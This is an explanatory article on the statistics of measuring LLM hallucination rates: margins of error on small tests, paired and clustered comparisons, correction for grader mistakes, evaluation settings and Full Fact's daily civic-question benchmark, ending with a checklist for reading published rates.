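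The standard formula works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time when a test had 100 questions. The problem is most obvious when errors are rare. If a model makes no errors on 20 questions, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never be wrong. If it makes two errors on 100 questions, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although an error rate can't be negative.

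Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that most statistical software includes. In these two examples, the Wilson intervals are 0–16% and 0.6–7.0%. For the 210 misses, the Wilson interval is almost the same as the usual one.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose a second model, B, answers the same 1,000 questions and gets 145 wrong, compared with 120 for the first model, A. The intervals for their error rates, 10–14% for A and 12–17% for B, overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the models differ. Treating the two results as independent gives a difference of 2.5 points with a margin of 3.0, which is inconclusive.

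That calculation doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. If some questions are hard for both, much of the variation in their scores is shared and cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models' scores on each question.

| | B wrong | B not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| A not wrong | 55 | 825 | 880 |
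| Total | 145 | 855 | 1,000 |

Only the 85 questions on which exactly one model was wrong can separate the two. If b is the number that only B got wrong and a the number that only A got wrong,

difference = (b − a) / n

standard error = √(a + b − (b − a)² / n) / n

The difference is still 2.5 points, but the standard error is now 0.92 points and the margin of error 1.8, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 4.3 points. If the models were equally prone to error, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The unpaired calculation used the same answers but couldn't support the conclusion that the models differ.

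Errors per miss needs a different method, such as the bootstrap, because A and B missed different questions. A tester draws 1,000 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' grades for each. The tester then recalculates the two rates and their difference, and repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

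Leaderboards seldom publish results for each question, so readers often can't do a paired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example, this rule gives a standard error of 1.0 points, compared with the correct 0.92. For two models with about 79% accuracy on a 3,000-question test, the rule implies that a gap of less than about 1.5 points is inconclusive. Wang tested the rule only on correctness scores, so it is less certain to hold for hallucination rates.

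A tester can also calculate beforehand the smallest difference a test is likely to detect. In Miller's example, a paired test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. This assumes that the tester knows each model's exact average score on every question. If each model instead gave one sampled answer per question, the test would need about 3,900 questions under the assumptions Miller uses elsewhere in the paper.

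### Why eight answers are not eight questions

Asking each question several times reduces the part of the error that comes from sampling. It doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With K answers to each question, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, falls to this fraction of its value for one answer:

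(1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling eight answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by 58%, whereas asking eight times as many questions would reduce it by 87.5%. In this case, eight answers to one question reduce the variance as much as single answers to 2.4 different questions, and no number of repeats would reduce it more than single answers to three questions.

A tester who counts 8,000 answers to 1,000 questions as 8,000 independent results will report a margin of error that is too small. Averaging the eight grades for each question, then calculating the standard error from the 1,000 averages, corrects this. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute, because the model then tends to get each question either always right or always wrong, which turns variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. On the coding test CRUXEval, Wang found that most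 of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

Related questions cause the same problem as repeated ones. PhantomBench puts each invented name into several prompts, and HalluHard checks several claims from one response. If the model recognises that a name is unfamiliar, it will probably do well on all the prompts that contain it. Such a group is a cluster, and the standard error has to allow for the similarity within clusters:

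clustered standard error = (1/n) √( Σ꜀ (Σᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄))² )

Here sᵢ꜀ is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The inner sum adds up how far the scores in one cluster lie above or below the average. If the scores all lie on the same side, the sum is large, and squaring it gives it more weight. If the scores are unrelated, their differences from the average tend to cancel out.

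Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, the clustered error was nearly twice the ordinary one, and on a third test it was only 10% larger. The correction can therefore be negligible or large enough to change the conclusion, and it is hard to guess which without calculating it. It also needs a fair number of clusters, because Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, are unreliable on small tests.

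Later work suggests that many published margins are still too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small, so the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. The paper uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions, so that paraphrases stay together. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, a simple check that would suit most tests, since finding a difference there means that something is wrong with the method.

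### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A margin of error covers only random variation from sampling. A grader that makes systematic mistakes can shift the measured rate, and adding questions won't fix that. A tester who has validated the grader against human labels can correct for the shift.

The correction uses two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly wrong responses that the grader marks wrong, and specificity is the share of all other responses that it correctly doesn't mark wrong. If p is the true error rate and q the observed one, then

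q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term is the errors that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader marks 8% of responses as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is then (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.92, or about 5.4%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 54 are wrong, and the grader catches 52 of them. It also marks 28 acceptable responses as wrong, so more than a third of the 80 apparent hallucinations are grading errors.

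The same grader affects high and low error rates very differently:

| True error rate | Observed error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 21.4% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0% | 3.0% |

When few responses are wrong, false alarms make up much of the observed rate. If a model's true rate fell from 5% to 1%, its observed rate would only halve. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a raw score is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point, which is 37.5% for this grader.

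The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If people labelled m₁ wrong responses and m₀ acceptable ones to validate the grader, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

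Suppose n is 1,000 and people labelled 100 wrong responses and 200 acceptable ones. The raw rate is 8% with a margin of 1.7 points, and the corrected rate is 5.4% with a margin of 3.1. More than half the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Labelling 1,000 acceptable responses instead of 200 would reduce the margin to 2.1 points, while labelling more wrong ones would barely change it. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the remaining effort.

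Validation sets are often too small to show whether a grader is accurate enough to measure a low rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Three false alarms in 94 are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. If a hallucination grader had the same record and flagged 8% of responses as hallucinated, the true hallucination rate could be anything from zero to about 8%.

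The formula also fails when the grader is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a grader that does no better than chance, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is near zero. In FACTS Grounding, the denominator is about 0.4 for the GPT-5 judge and 0.3 for the Gemini judge. Dividing by these numbers makes any error in the raw score two and a half to three times as large.

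Using one validation set for several models also assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on all of them. If it does, the correction changes the size of the gap between two models but not which one is ahead. If it wrongly fails 3% of one model's acceptable responses and 5% of another's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers, two equally accurate models will appear to differ by about two points. A paired test with thousands of questions would then show a "significant" difference that came entirely from the grader. Testers should label some responses from every model they compare.

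### Settings to hold fixed and report

Two runs can also differ because the tester changed a setting. Testers need to keep seven settings fixed and report them with the results: the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question), permission to abstain, search, temperature and the date. The date matters because facts change and a company can update the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Changing one setting can have a far larger effect than the two-point margin in the opening example. For instance, search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard.

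To measure the effect of one setting, a tester should keep the other six the same. When comparing two products as people use them, the tester may have to let several settings vary, because each company chooses its own system prompt and search tool. The result is still useful for comparing the products, but it doesn't show which model is better at recalling facts.

### The same questions every day

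Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is running a test in which it deliberately varies only the date. It asks leading models the same questions every day and plans to publish the results in full, according to *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 after ten weeks of testing. The test covers five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

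For the first phase, staff labelled repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods associated with some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact also found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

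A model can answer a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday even if nothing has changed between the two days. If it has a 70% chance of being correct each day, it will go from wrong to right on 21% of pairs of consecutive days through sampling alone, or about 14 times in ten weeks on average. To find out whether the date matters, a tester has to ask the question several times on each day. One correct answer out of eight on Sunday and seven out of eight on Monday would be good evidence of a real change, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Even then, the cause could be a new model version, a new system prompt or different search results.

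Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions would produce 1,540 answers per model. If 12% of them were wrong, treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. If each model always gave the same answer to the same question, there would be only 22 independent results, and the margin would be about 14 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, so the test can't provide a precise error rate for civic questions in general.

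A fixed set of questions is much better for measuring how a chatbot handles those questions than for estimating its general error rate. Wang notes that a tester who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore the error that comes from choosing them. This applies to someone who needs to know whether chatbots describe the voter ID rules correctly. For a general error rate, it is better to keep changing the questions, as Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* did when it tested six commercial chatbots on current news from six regional BBC services. But new questions can't show whether the answer to an old one has changed.

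### A checklist for reading a published hallucination rate

1. **Denominator.** Did the publisher divide the errors by all questions, by attempts or by misses? How often did the model decline?
2. **Independent questions.** How many were there, not counting repeated answers, paraphrases or claims from the same response? For a rate r on n questions, the margin is roughly 2√(r(1 − r)/n), and it is unreliable if there are fewer than a few hundred questions or hardly any errors.
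3. **Comparison.** Did both models answer the same questions under the same settings? Is the gap larger than the margin for the difference?
4. **Grader.** How often does it mark acceptable responses wrong? If that share is close to the published rate, most of the reported errors may be false alarms.
5. **Settings.** Which model version, reasoning effort, system prompt and temperature did the tester use? Could the model search or abstain, and on what date did it answer?
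6. **Questions.** Did the makers choose them to be hard, obscure or misleading? A rate on such questions is a poor estimate of how often the model errs in ordinary use.
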